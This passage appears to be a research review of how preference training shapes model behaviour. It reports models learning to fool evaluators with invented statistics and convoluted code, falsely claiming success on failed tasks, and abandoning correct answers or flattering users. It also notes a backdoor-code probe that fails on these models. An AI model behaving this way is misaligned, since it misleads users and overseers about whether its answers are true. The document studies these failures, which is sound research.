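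The rise was also widespread among the evaluators. Error rates increased for 71% of them under the task-specific reward, 76% under the general reward and 90% in programming. A paired test gave p-values of 0.003, 0.003 and 0.049, respectively. The programming result is borderline, which is unsurprising with ten people.

Lower effort does not explain the change either, at least for code. The programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, with more variety. For question answering the evidence is weaker, because evaluators used the full three minutes for both checkpoints, so time spent can't show a difference in effort.

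### How wrong answers got past the evaluators

Wen and colleagues read the evaluators' written reasons alongside the answers. In question answering, both checkpoints invented evidence, but the starting model's was often irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained model produced statistics and quotations that seemed conclusive, and one evaluator cited the statistics as the reason for agreeing. The trained model also argued for the same option throughout, whereas the starting model sometimes switched from one option to the other. The trained model's reasoning errors were subtler too. Each of these changes removes a cue that hurried readers use to reject an answer, and none requires the ability to identify the right option.

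In programming, the trained model's wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that an evaluator wrote, while the starting model's typically failed the first. For one problem, the starting model's program passed 58.1% of the full APPS tests and the trained model's passed 32.6%. The evaluator rejected the starting model's program because its clear structure made a missing condition easy to spot. The trained model's program was hard to follow, so the evaluator wrote three tests and accepted the program when it passed them all.

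The team supported part of this account with measurements. Among incorrect programs, the trained model's had fewer helper functions and more complicated branching. The other patterns come from selected cases, which show how evaluators went wrong but not how often they went wrong in each way.

A cheaper detection method failed on the same programs. Earlier researchers had trained a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to spot flawed code from a model deliberately trained to write it in response to a trigger. The probe scored 99.3% on that task, where chance is 50%. On the models from this study, even a strengthened version did little better than chance. Researchers therefore can't assume that a detector built on deliberately deceptive models will replace human ratings.

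### Rewarding correctness itself

Reinforcement learning might make wrong answers more persuasive regardless of the reward. To test this, Wen and colleagues trained the models again with the true goal as the reward. They rewarded the question-answering model only for picking the correct option, and the programming model only for passing every APPS test. Evaluators then judged answers to 160 of the original 250 questions.

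This time correctness rose, while approval rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased far less than under the imperfect rewards. In question answering, training had improved the model's choice of option but not its arguments, so evaluators found the explanations unconvincing and often marked "unsure". In programming, evaluators became more confident, and their confidence matched the truth better.

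The most informative part of the study compares two programming runs that both rewarded code for passing tests. The main difference was that one run used two easy tests and the other used the full set. The model trained with the two easy tests became better at writing wrong programs that looked right. A developer with a more thorough check can therefore reduce the problem without changing the raters.

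In the question-answering comparison, training made the model more accurate, but the evaluators hardly noticed because its arguments stayed poor. A developer who relied on their ratings would have seen little reason to prefer the more accurate model.

Wen and colleagues also cite the rise in correctness as a sign that their reinforcement learning code worked. The rise shows that the training could improve accuracy when the reward was for accuracy, but not that the model and the reward models had enough information to do so in the main experiment. The later critique is about whether they had enough.

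### The dispute over the training set-up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll set out to extend the study but came to question it. They used the original code to rerun the question-answering experiment with the general reward. As in the original study, the reward rose during training while accuracy fell slightly. But about 98% of the trained model's answers were the same letter, A in some runs and B in others. The starting checkpoint already chose B 88.5% of the time.

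The cause was in the code, which cut each story to 482 tokens during reinforcement learning, about a tenth of the average passage. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll had GPT-4o compare the cut and full versions, and it judged that 86–88% of the cut stories no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models received only the question, the two options and the model's argument, without any of the story. A model in this position can raise its reward by arguing better but not by being right, because it can't find the answer and the reward model couldn't recognise it.

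This also explains why the question-answering model was right about 52% of the time before training and about 50% after it, which is roughly what guessing would score on a two-option test. Many of its correct answers were therefore lucky guesses with invented support. An evaluator who approved one of these judged the answer correctly but accepted a bad argument for it.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll then fixed the set-up. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Llama 2 can't take in that much text, so they switched to Llama 3.1 8B. They also had the model reason before giving its answer and changed the reward model's prompt. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward rose, the opposite of the original pattern.

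In a further run, the critics restored the original restrictions, truncating the stories for the model and withholding them from the reward model, but kept the new model and prompts. Accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern of reward rising while accuracy fell did not return. This suggests that the original finding is fragile, since a newer model or modestly different prompts were enough to remove it. It also weakens the critics' claim that the missing information was entirely responsible, because that information was still missing in this run.

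For programming, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense code that was harder for evaluators to read. They did not retrain the programming model, and they say they would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of that effect.

The original team's reply was published with the forum version of the critique on 1 December 2025. They said that a flawed reward was the point of the experiment, and that they had not prompted the model to deceive, trained it to deceive, or rewarded deception. They argued that an exploitable reward does not make the resulting behaviour intentional, since ordinary preference models can be exploited too. They withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who lack time to check a long document. They also said that cutting off inputs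 is common in popular training software, and that developers with less computing power than the largest companies may still have to do it.

The reply's case for using a poorly informed judge is stronger than its case for cutting the stories. Raters who can't check an answer are common, and it is reasonable to simulate them. Hiding most of the story from the model is harder to justify, because a model that could read the relevant passage might have earned some of its higher score by finding the right answer. The paper didn't mention either restriction, so readers took the result as evidence about standard practice.

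Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not rerun the human ratings, so they measured how correctness changed but not how convincing the wrong answers became. If raters approved 80% of correct answers throughout, and training raised correctness from 0.49 to 0.72 but also raised the false positive rate from 0.40 to 0.65, the gap between approval and correctness would shrink from 0.11 to 0.04 even though the remaining errors would be much harder to catch. The repaired experiment shows that the original effect sizes for question answering are unreliable estimates for normal training, but not whether the repaired model's errors fooled people more often.

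Other work on feedback training gives mixed results. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that after RLHF more than 80% of a model's responses received the top rating from evaluators, a 48% increase, while misleading language also became more common. Vague hedging rose by about 9.8% and empty rhetoric by 6.1% on its political questions. These figures measure styles of language, so they don't show whether the evaluators accepted more false answers. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) compared how often released SFT and DPO checkpoints, including the 8B and 70B versions of Tülu 3, faked an answer to a harmful request. The SFT checkpoints did so slightly more often, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.44). The test covered only a few checkpoints and a different kind of misleading answer, so it is weak evidence that preference training is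 harmless.

### Whether a model admits that it failed

A model that fails to solve a problem may also mislead by omission, presenting its last attempt as a solution, or it may say that it failed. A rater will almost always reject an answer of the second kind, so how often a model admits failure directly affects the false positive rate.

Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied whether models admit failure when the reward depends only on whether a program accepts the answer. Their main task was Countdown, in which a model must combine four numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small Alibaba model, on 865 correct solutions and 135 examples that ended by reporting failure. They then ran 300 steps of reinforcement learning that rewarded correct solutions but not honest reports of failure. They repeated this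 20 times, changing only the random seed, and measured *failure disclosure*, the share of finished but wrong attempts in which the model admitted it had failed.

The models ended up with similar ability, solving between 34% and 49% of the test problems, but their rates of disclosing failure ranged from 26% to 90%. The standard deviation of the disclosure rate was 3.9 times that of the solving rate. In 20 runs on Ai2's 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, it was 7.5 times as large, with disclosure rates between 7% and 90%. In some undisclosed failures, the model ended without comment. In others it claimed success, and in the Qwen runs these false claims made up between 9% and 28% of all finished failures.

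Average disclosure fell from 68% before reinforcement learning to 63% after it, but half of the 20 runs ended with higher disclosure than the starting model. The training did not support the habit of disclosing, so small chance events pushed it in either direction.

Feng and colleagues showed that even small accidents of training can change how often a model discloses. In one test, they kept the seed and data fixed and changed only how the computer split each batch, which alters the rounding of numbers but not the mathematics of training. Across six such versions, disclosure ranged from 19% to 85%. In another test, they restored a model halfway through training and continued it ten times with different random sampling. In the most extreme of eight such tests, the ten copies ended with disclosure between 11% and 88%.

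The instability also affects behavior other than admissions of failure. The team trained models to say "Thanks for the question" with no rule for when to say it, and after reinforcement learning the phrase appeared in between 0% and 90% of responses. When they tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, all 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at step 150, and 19 still did at step 300.

Feng and colleagues used no human raters, but their figures show what could happen to approval. If raters accepted 5% of wrong answers that admit failure and 60% of those that don't, the false positive rate would be about 0.10 with disclosure at 90% and about 0.46 with disclosure at 26%. Two runs of the same recipe, with nearly the same accuracy, could therefore differ more in false positive rate than the checkpoints before and after training did in any set-up Wen and colleagues tested.

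The size of the swing depends on the conditions. The Countdown prompts were problems that the starting model had failed and admitted to failing, which makes changes in disclosure easy to detect but gives little evidence about ordinary use. Shortly before most of the experiments, the researchers had also trained the model to report its failures. They found the same instability in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that they had only instructed to report failures, although the share of problems it solved also varied widely. Smaller tests on Google's Gemma and Microsoft's Phi models showed no comparable spread.

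The team reduced the variation by penalising the model for drifting from its starting behaviour on wrong but properly formatted answers. In the 1.5-billion-parameter Countdown runs, the penalty cut the standard deviation of disclosure from 0.189 to 0.089, but the models solved fewer problems. In a 7-billion-parameter model, it also cut false claims of success from 27% to 14% of finished but failed attempts, and the solving rate rose slightly.

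Wen and colleagues reported one trained model for each set-up, and a released lineage such as Olmo 3 is also a single run of its recipe. If raters accept more wrong answers after a training stage, a before-and-after comparison shows only that the change happened in that model. To learn whether the stage tends to cause it, researchers would have to rerun the stage several times, which the public data and code of a fully open family allow.

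## The preference stage of Olmo 3

During the DPO stage, the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct model became much more willing to drop a correct answer when the user objected. To find the cause, Camila Blank and colleagues reran the stage with altered preference pairs in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (August 2026). The behaviour, which they call sycophantic agreement, is a form of capitulation. The experiments had no raters, so they measure how much correctness the model loses when a user objects, rather than the gap between approval and correctness.

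### Objecting to correct answers

Blank and colleagues built their test from the multiple-choice questions in MMLU. They ran 49 checkpoints on all 14,042 questions, found 1,032 that every checkpoint answered correctly, and kept 1,000 of them. This means no model can score better just by knowing more.

After the model answers, the user objects in one of 11 ways. The mildest is "Are you sure?" and one of the bluntest is "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." Others appeal to a textbook, an expert or most people. The user never proposes a different answer. The model must then reply with a single letter. The capitulation rate is the share of these replies that switch to a wrong option, averaged over the 11 objections.

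The model gave in to objections 12.5% of the time after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after RLVR. DPO raised the rate for ten of the 11 objections, and neither the SFT nor the DPO checkpoint ever gave in to the other one. Accuracy on the full MMLU set rose slightly, from 56.3% after SFT to 57.5% after DPO and 58.0% after RLVR. But on the 1,000 test questions, correctness after an objection fell from about 88% to about 68% at DPO. A developer who looked only at MMLU would have missed this drop.

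These rates probably understate how often the model gives in, because questions that all 49 checkpoints can answer are easy. In a separate check on 500 questions that the SFT checkpoint answered correctly, it gave in 22.6% of the time.

Blank and colleagues also tried six objections that name a specific wrong option, such as "But isn't the answer B?". The table gives both sets of results, along with those for Tülu 3 8B.

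| Checkpoint | Gives in when no option is named (%) | Gives in when a wrong option is named (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, after SFT | 12.5 | 97.5 | 56.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, after DPO | 31.6 | 96.7 | 57.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B, final | 33.0 | 94.5 | 58.0 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after SFT | 11.4 | 71.4 | 57.6 |
| Tülu 3 8B, after DPO | 7.0 | 61.2 | 57.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B, final | 5.3 | 65.7 | 57.8 |

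When the user named a wrong option, the Olmo 3 SFT checkpoint already accepted it almost every time, so DPO could hardly raise the rate. Blank and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect their findings, which rest on comparisons between models and not on absolute rates. But it does narrow them, because DPO made Olmo 3 more likely to yield only when the user objected without naming an option. A test that used only named options would have found no change at this stage.

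Tülu 3 was also trained with DPO, but its capitulation rate fell. DPO alone therefore can't explain the rise in Olmo 3, and the preference pairs are the most likely cause.

### Changing the preference pairs

About half of the Olmo 3 preference pairs come from delta learning and about half from GPT-4.1's judgments. Blank and colleagues ran DPO from the SFT checkpoint on each half separately. The capitulation rate was 21.1% with only the judged pairs. With only the delta-learning pairs it was 38.1% in the detailed results (35% in the main text), which is higher than with the full mixture.

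On the same test, Qwen3 32B, which wrote the chosen responses in the delta-learning pairs, capitulated 13.6% of the time, while Qwen3 0.6B, which wrote the rejected ones, capitulated only 0.6% of the time. The judged pairs draw on 23 models, so no single model's habits could stand out in the chosen responses. Blank and colleagues suggest that the judged pairs still raised capitulation because larger models tend both to capitulate more and to write the responses that a judge prefers.

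If the results of Ai2's own trials, described earlier, carry over, dropping the delta-learning half of the pairs would reduce capitulation by about ten points but also lower benchmark performance by about three.

To test whether the student inherits the difference between its teachers, Blank and colleagues generated new responses to the delta-learning prompts with nine models from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. They trained 15 more students, each with two teachers from the same family. The table shows four pairs of teachers, each in both orders.

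| Chosen teacher (its capitulation rate, %) | Rejected teacher (its capitulation rate, %) | Student's capitulation rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (13.6) | Qwen3 0.6B (0.6) | 38.1 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (0.6) | Qwen3 32B (13.6) | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2) | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9) | 5.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1) | 17.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4) | 11.9 |
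| Qwen3 14B (5.3) | Qwen3 4B (6.7) | 24.5 |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7) | Qwen3 14B (5.3) | 6.6 |

Blank and colleagues used ln(s_C/s_R) as a predictor, where s_C and s_R are the capitulation rates of the chosen and rejected teachers. The value is positive when the chosen teacher gives in more often than the rejected one, negative when it gives in less often, and zero when the rates are equal. It accounted for 76% of the variation among the students (R² = 0.76).

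Reversing the labels on the original pairs shows the effect most clearly. With Qwen3 0.6B's responses marked as chosen, the student gave in 0.6% of the time instead of 38.1%. But training a student to prefer the weaker model's writing makes it worse at everything else, so reversing the labels is not a remedy. The student's MMLU accuracy fell to 39.3%, partly because about a fifth of its answers contained no readable choice.

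The overall correlation depends heavily on one teacher, Qwen3 0.6B. It gives in so rarely that any ratio involving it is extreme, and it appears in six of the 16 combinations, counting the original one. Fitting the same line to the other ten, using the published rates, gives an R² of only about 0.18. Among those ten, the difference in ability between the teachers sometimes predicts the result better than the difference in capitulation. Qwen3 14B gives in slightly less often than Qwen3 4B, yet choosing its responses doubled the student's rate. With OLMo 2, by contrast, choosing responses from the larger model, which gives in less often, left the student's rate about where it started. Large differences in capitulation between teachers therefore seem to carry over to the student reliably, while the effects of small ones are hard to separate from those of general ability.

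Each combination also has only one student. Blank and colleagues report error margins mostly under one point, but these reflect the number of questions, not the chance variation between training runs. Feng and colleagues found that this variation could be very large for a habit that the reward doesn't control. The reversed pairs differ by too much for this to matter, but an individual row in the table could change.

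### Other models and other training objectives

Blank and colleagues repeated the experiment on Tülu 3. They kept its prompts but had Qwen3 32B write the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected ones. The SFT checkpoint capitulated 11.4% of the time. Ai2's original judged pairs had lowered that rate to 7.0%, but training the same checkpoint on the new pairs raised it to 27.0%, and training it on the Olmo 3 preference set raised it to 28.6%. The prompts and the base model therefore matter less than the source of the responses.

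When the user named a wrong option, however, both retrained Tülu models gave in less often than the SFT checkpoint, about 60% of the time instead of 71%. They became more likely to give in to a vague objection but slightly less likely to adopt a particular wrong answer, a difference that a single sycophancy score would hide.

To test whether the problem was specific to DPO, the team then trained the Olmo 3 SFT checkpoint with six other objectives that also learn from both good and bad examples (KTO, two versions of APO, IPO, ORPO and SimPO). All six gave capitulation rates at or above DPO's, from 32.4% to 44.5%. The highest figure is doubtful, because that model gave no readable answer in almost half of its second replies.

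Finally, they fine-tuned the SFT checkpoint on the chosen responses alone. The rate rose to 21.3%, an increase less than half as large as DPO's. Most of DPO's increase therefore comes from learning the contrast between chosen and rejected responses, and the rest comes from imitating the chosen ones.

### How a difference between teachers reaches the student

DPO starts from a reference model, here the SFT checkpoint, and trains a copy of it. Write π_ref(y) for the probability that the reference model gives response y, and π(y) for the copy's probability. DPO in effect assigns each response a reward

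r(y) = b · ln(π(y) / π_ref(y)),

where b sets how firmly training holds the copy near its starting point. Training adjusts π until differences in this reward predict which response in each pair carries the "chosen" label.

Now suppose that teacher C writes every chosen response and teacher R every rejected one. Let p_C(y) and p_R(y) be the probabilities that each would write y. Someone who sees two responses, y and y′, with the labels removed can work out the odds that y is the chosen one:

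odds = [p_C(y) · p_R(y′)] / [p_C(y′) · p_R(y)].

The logarithm of these odds is ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y)) minus the same expression for y′. The reward that best predicts the labels is therefore r(y) = ln(p_C(y)/p_R(y)), give or take a constant. Putting this into the first formula gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · (p_C(y) / p_R(y))^(1/b).

The student becomes more likely to do whatever C does more often than R. The formula counts quality only as far as C's responses are better than R's, and it treats any other difference between the teachers' habits the same way. If both teachers gave in half the time, the student's tendency to give in would not change, because the teachers' probabilities would cancel.

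A rough calculation can predict whether a student will give in more or less often after training. It assumes that giving in and standing firm are the only possible replies and that b is 1. The SFT checkpoint gives in 12.5% of the time, or odds of 1 to 7. Qwen3 32B is about 23 times as likely as Qwen3 0.6B to give in and 0.87 times as likely to stand firm, so the odds of giving in rise by a factor of about 26, to a rate of 79%. With the teachers reversed, the odds fall by the same factor, to a rate of 0.5%. The trained students gave in 38.1% and 0.6% of the time, respectively. The calculation doesn't predict the size of the change because actual training makes one pass through a limited set of pairs with a different b.

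The derivation covers only responses to the prompts in the training data, and hardly any of those prompts contain a user objecting to an answer. For the teachers' difference to appear in the test, a student that learns to write like C instead of R on ordinary requests must also come to behave like C when challenged. To connect the derivation to the test, Blank and colleagues use the ratio of capitulation rates as a stand-in for the ratio of probabilities. Their correlation is evidence that the habit carries over, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. Earlier work on *subliminal learning* similarly found that models pick up traits from another model's output that shows no visible trace of them.

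The student may also learn something broader than sycophancy. Qwen3 0.6B rarely changes its answer when the user merely objects, but it gave in 59.1% of the time when the user named a wrong option, more often than Qwen3 32B at 54.0%. It may repeat its letter after a simple objection only because the user offers no replacement. A student that learns to be unlike it could learn to pay more attention to what the user writes, which is useful on most requests and harmful when the user is wrong.

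### Searching the pairs for the cause

If some of the pairs showed a model giving in to a user, a developer could delete them. Giving in takes several turns of conversation, and only 4% of the Olmo 3 pairs, about 10,000, have more than one. Blank and colleagues searched these for phrases in which a user corrects the model and found 257 candidates. A language model then picked out 11 that concerned facts. In those 11, the user typically asked for facts that an earlier reply had missed. Both responses did as the user asked, and the chosen one was simply better.

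The pairs might still teach agreement by favouring responses that go along with whatever the user believes. To test this, Blank and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 score every pair without knowing which response was chosen. Among both chosen and rejected responses, about 6% agreed with a view the user had expressed. When only one response endorsed the user's view, it was the chosen one in 10.6% of cases where the view was false and 87.3% where it was true. Read at face value, these pairs teach a model to agree with users who are right and correct those who are wrong.

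The team then tried *data attribution*, which ranks training examples by how much they seem to have contributed to a behaviour. Using a borrowed method, they measured how DPO changed the model's internal activity on prompts where the behaviour changed. They then measured how that activity differs between the chosen and rejected response in each training pair, and ranked the pairs by how closely the two differences point in the same direction. Some pairs will rank highest even if none of them matter, so the team tested the ranking by deleting the top pairs and training again. Deleting up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs did not reduce capitulation.

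They also looked for a subset that would make the student worse. They ranked the delta-learning pairs by how strongly each favoured the kind of response the model gives when instructed to yield to social pressure, and trained on the top 25,000. With Ai2's training settings, the student gave in no more often than one trained on 25,000 random pairs, and with more aggressive settings the difference stayed under three points. The same selection method did produce a more sycophantic student from Tulu 2.5, an older preference set that mixes sources such as Stack Exchange, so the method can find a concentrated signal when one exists.

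The number of pairs did matter. Students trained on random samples of the delta-learning pairs gave in 14.3% of the time with 10,000 pairs, 17.9% with 20,000, 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000. About 75,000 pairs were enough to match the official DPO checkpoint, so a developer could randomly discard over 70% of the preference set without reducing the problem. This is consistent with nearly every pair contributing a little.

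Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, searched the same data independently that November. They work at Goodfire, which had earlier traced a decline in Olmo 3's safety to individual preference examples. Their LLM judge labelled fewer than 1% of the responses sycophantic, and more of these were rejected than chosen. They also built their own internal direction for capitulation, which steered the model toward giving in more effectively than the original direction did. Removing the 30,000 pairs that best matched the new direction produced a small but statistically significant reduction in capitulation. The direction was activated mostly by sentence boundaries and formatting, much as a random direction would be. Because they used the same objection test as Blank and colleagues, their work confirms the search of the data but doesn't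 validate the test.

### A behaviour that filtering did reduce

The method that failed on capitulation had worked on the previous generation of the same family, when Xiao and Aranguri (2026) applied it to OLMo 2 7B in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*. That model's DPO set contains 378,341 pairs, with responses written by a pool of 20 models and scored by GPT-4o. In each pair, the chosen response is the one that scored highest, and the rejected response is picked at random from the others.

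Xiao and Aranguri compared many user prompts with many training pairs and grouped those whose internal directions matched, without choosing a behaviour to look for in advance. Some groups were harmless, such as one in which DPO had taught the model to put titles in bold. Another led them to a safety problem in which the model, after DPO, sometimes complied with a type of request it had almost always refused before.

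They retrained OLMo 2 several times with altered preference data. With the original data, the DPO model responded harmfully to 7.6% of their test prompts. Removing the 30,000 pairs the method ranked highest cut this rate to 2.9%, a reduction of 63%, while removing 30,000 random pairs cut it only to 6.7%. Swapping the chosen and rejected responses in the top 30,000 pairs reduced the harmful response rate by 78%, but the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 72.5% to about 68%. Removing every pair whose chosen response came from one of four over-represented source models reduced the harmful response rate by up to 85%.

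The cause was visible in the top-ranked pairs, where the chosen response complied with a request it should have refused and the rejected response refused it. GPT-4o's scoring had mislabeled these pairs. An ordinary LLM judge that scored responses for harmful content also found many of them, and removing the 30,000 pairs it ranked highest cut the rate to 3.6%. The internal method's main advantage was its price, about $30 to rank the whole set compared with $500 for the judge.

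Rosser and Lee found a similar divide in supervised fine-tuning. They ran Olmo 3's Think SFT stage on a 1% sample of the data, picked seven habits that appeared after training, and removed the 10% or 25% of examples that each of several attribution methods ranked as most responsible for each habit. For most habits, this reduced the behavior no more than removing examples at random. One of these habits was telling upset users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained anything like that phrase, yet removing the top-ranked 10% did not make the model use it less. The exception was refusing harmful requests, which weakened when the right examples were removed and came back when they were added to a training set of only coding problems.

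Rosser and Lee also tested their tools by mixing 6,000 harmful examples of financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. The best attribution methods removed most or all of the resulting misbehaviour. Rosser and Lee offer two explanations for the methods' failures on Olmo 3. The habits may be spread thinly over all the data, as Blank and colleagues conclude for capitulation, or the model may already have acquired them in mid-training, so that any fine-tuning as an assistant brings them out. Other researchers also trace some sycophantic habits to training before the preference stage.

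You can tell from a single response whether a model refused, so a mislabelled pair is easy to find and delete. Standing by an answer when challenged involves an earlier turn, which almost none of the Olmo 3 pairs contain. The comparison with OLMo 2 isn't perfectly controlled, because OLMo 2 also used judged pairs from many models instead of two fixed teachers. Filtering might work better on capitulation in a judged data set, but nobody has tried it on the judged half of the Olmo 3 pairs alone.

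### When raters prefer agreement

Blank and colleagues blame the choice of teachers, while Shapira and colleagues blame preference judgments that favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues' theory predicts that agreement grows when the reward favours it. The change scales with p(1 − p), where p is the share of the starting model's responses that agree, so it is largest when the model is evenly split and close to zero when the model almost always agrees or almost never does.

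They then ask how a reward comes to favour agreement. Only *mixed pairs*, in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them, are relevant to this question. For each mixed pair, one can compute the log-odds that raters prefer the agreeing response. If the reward model can represent the raters' preferences exactly, it favours agreement whenever the average of these log-odds is positive.

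The reward can favour correction even when most raters prefer agreement in most pairs. Suppose that in nine out of ten mixed pairs, raters prefer the agreeing response 60% of the time, which gives log-odds of about +0.41 each. In the tenth pair, the agreeing response is absurd and raters prefer it only 1% of the time, which gives about −4.6. The average is roughly −0.1, so the reward slightly favours correction.

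Shapira and colleagues tested the optimisation half of the theory without training a new model. For each prompt, they drew several responses from an instruction-tuned model and kept the one that a public reward model scored highest. Choosing from more responses made agreement more common on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and rarer on prompts where it favoured correction. This supports the claim that optimisation amplifies whatever tilt the reward has.

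For Olmo 3, the theory predicts a change in the wrong direction. Among the mixed pairs where the user held a false belief, the agreeing response was chosen only 10.6% of the time, or log-odds of about −2.1. This figure pools all the prompts, whereas the theory applies to each prompt separately, but the sign is hardly in doubt. On this evidence, the theory predicts that DPO would make the model better at correcting mistaken users.

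That may well have happened. Correcting a false belief in a user's first message is a different skill from standing by a correct answer after the user objects, and Blank and colleagues tested only the second. The theory concerns prompts like those in the preference data, which contain almost no objections. A model could therefore improve at one skill while getting worse at the other.

The two accounts lead to different precautions. A developer who follows Shapira and colleagues would check that raters had not favoured agreement in the mixed pairs. The Olmo 3 pairs pass that check. A developer who follows Blank and colleagues would test the teachers on the behaviours that matter before generating any data. Blank and colleagues recommend taking the chosen and rejected responses from models that give in about equally often, which in practice means letting a judge pick from a large pool. Their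 students had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and came from two families, so the recommendation is untested on larger models.

Both groups also considered changing the training instead of the data. Shapira and colleagues derive a reward penalty for responses that endorse a user's false belief, just large enough to keep agreement from rising above its starting level, but they have not tested it. It would have little effect on the Olmo 3 pairs, because the agreeing response is usually already the rejected one.

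During DPO, Fel and colleagues measured how far the model's preference for the chosen response depended on the internal direction for capitulation, and added a penalty for that dependence. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 then kept nearly all the benchmark gains from DPO while giving in about as often as it had after SFT. The method also worked on OLMo 2 13B and Olmo 3 32B. Filtering the data, lowering the learning rate and several other methods reduced capitulation only by giving up benchmark gains. These results suggest that a model can gain ability from delta learning without becoming more likely to abandon correct answers. They also suggest that the increase in capitulation comes from the combined effect of the pairs during training, so examining them one by one is unlikely to reveal the cause.

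## Three sycophancy tests on three families

The evidence that DPO made Olmo 3 quicker to drop correct answers comes from one kind of test. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues published a broader comparison, *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They ran three sycophancy tests on the base, SFT, preference and final checkpoints of SmolLM3 3B, Olmo 3 7B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B. They conclude that most of the sycophancy was present by the end of SFT and that preference training played a secondary role.

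SmolLM3's preference stage used APO, a relative of DPO. The final SmolLM3 model blends the weights after APO with those of a version trained on long documents. For Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, the final checkpoint is the one after RLVR.

### What the tests measure

The rebuttal test, SycEval, uses 500 school mathematics problems and 500 medical questions. The model answers, and GPT-5.4 mini compares the answer with a reference. If the answer is correct, GPT-5.5 invents a wrong alternative, and the model receives it in four versions: a plain statement, a claim of expertise, an argument, and a citation of a nonexistent paper. The model receives each version twice, as a reply to its answer and as a note before the question in a new conversation, which makes eight attempts per question. The score is the share of attempts that turn a correct answer into an incorrect one.

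A reply to the model's answer tests capitulation, while a note before the question tests deference, because the model has not yet answered in that conversation. The published score pools the results of both tests, so it can't show whether a training stage changed only one of these behaviors.

In the opinion test, a fictional user gives a short biography and a view on philosophy, politics or language research, then asks the model to choose between two positions. GPT-4o mini decides whether the response sides with the user. These questions have no verified answers, and a score of 50% is neutral. Yang and colleagues discard responses that take no clear side, so refusing to choose doesn't lower a model's score.

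The advice test, ELEPHANT, measures how much a model spares the user's feelings. It includes 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and 3,777 statements that rest on an assumption. GPT-4o marks whether a response validates the user's feelings, avoids direct guidance, or accepts the user's framing. It marked 19% of people's answers to the advice requests as validating, compared with 84% of Olmo 3's answers after SFT.

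All three tests depend on LLM judges, but to different degrees. A mathematics answer is a single number, which is easy to check. In the medical test, the judge has to decide whether a free-form response matches the substance of a reference passage cut to 600 characters. In the advice test, the judge's opinion is the whole measurement. Using the same judge at every checkpoint cancels a constant bias, but not one that varies with writing style. Preference training changes style, so a judge that mistakes a warmer tone for validation could report a rise in sycophancy when the advice had not changed.

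### Scores at each stage

The table gives the scores as percentages. A higher score means more sycophancy.

| Test | Model | Base | SFT | Preference | Final | Change at preference stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuttal | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 | −5.4 |
| Rebuttal | Olmo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 | +3.3 |
| Rebuttal | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 | −5.8 |
| Opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 | 0.0 |
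| Opinion | Olmo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 | +2.2 |
| Opinion | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 | +7.2 |
| Advice | SmolLM3 3B | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 | −2.4 |
| Advice | Olmo 3 7B | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 | +4.0 |
| Advice | Tülu 3 8B | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 | −0.8 |

In every row, the SFT checkpoint's score is at least 92% of the score after the preference stage. That stage raised the score in four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 points on average.

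Olmo 3's score rose on all three tests, Tülu 3's on one, and SmolLM3's on none. The average change across all nine comparisons is only +0.3 points, because falls in the other two families offset the rises in Olmo 3. We can infer little about any particular recipe from this average.

The preference data may explain this pattern. SmolLM3 trained on delta-learning pairs only for its reasoning mode, which Yang and colleagues switched off. For ordinary answers, it trained on the same GPT-4o-judged pairs as Tülu 3, and the two models' rebuttal scores fell by similar amounts. Olmo 3 learned to give ordinary answers partly from delta-learning pairs, which Blank and colleagues found to be the main source of its capitulation. The comparison is only suggestive, since SmolLM3 trained on both kinds of pair together and had a different base model.

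The 92% figure also understates the importance of the preference stage in some comparisons. It is the ratio of Tülu 3's opinion score before DPO (84.8) to its score after (92.0). The base model scored 72.1, so DPO contributed 7.2 of the 19.9 points added since pretraining, or about 36%. The same increase cut the share of responses that sided against the user almost in half, from 15.2% to 8.0%. The ratio is still above 90% because the score was already high before DPO.

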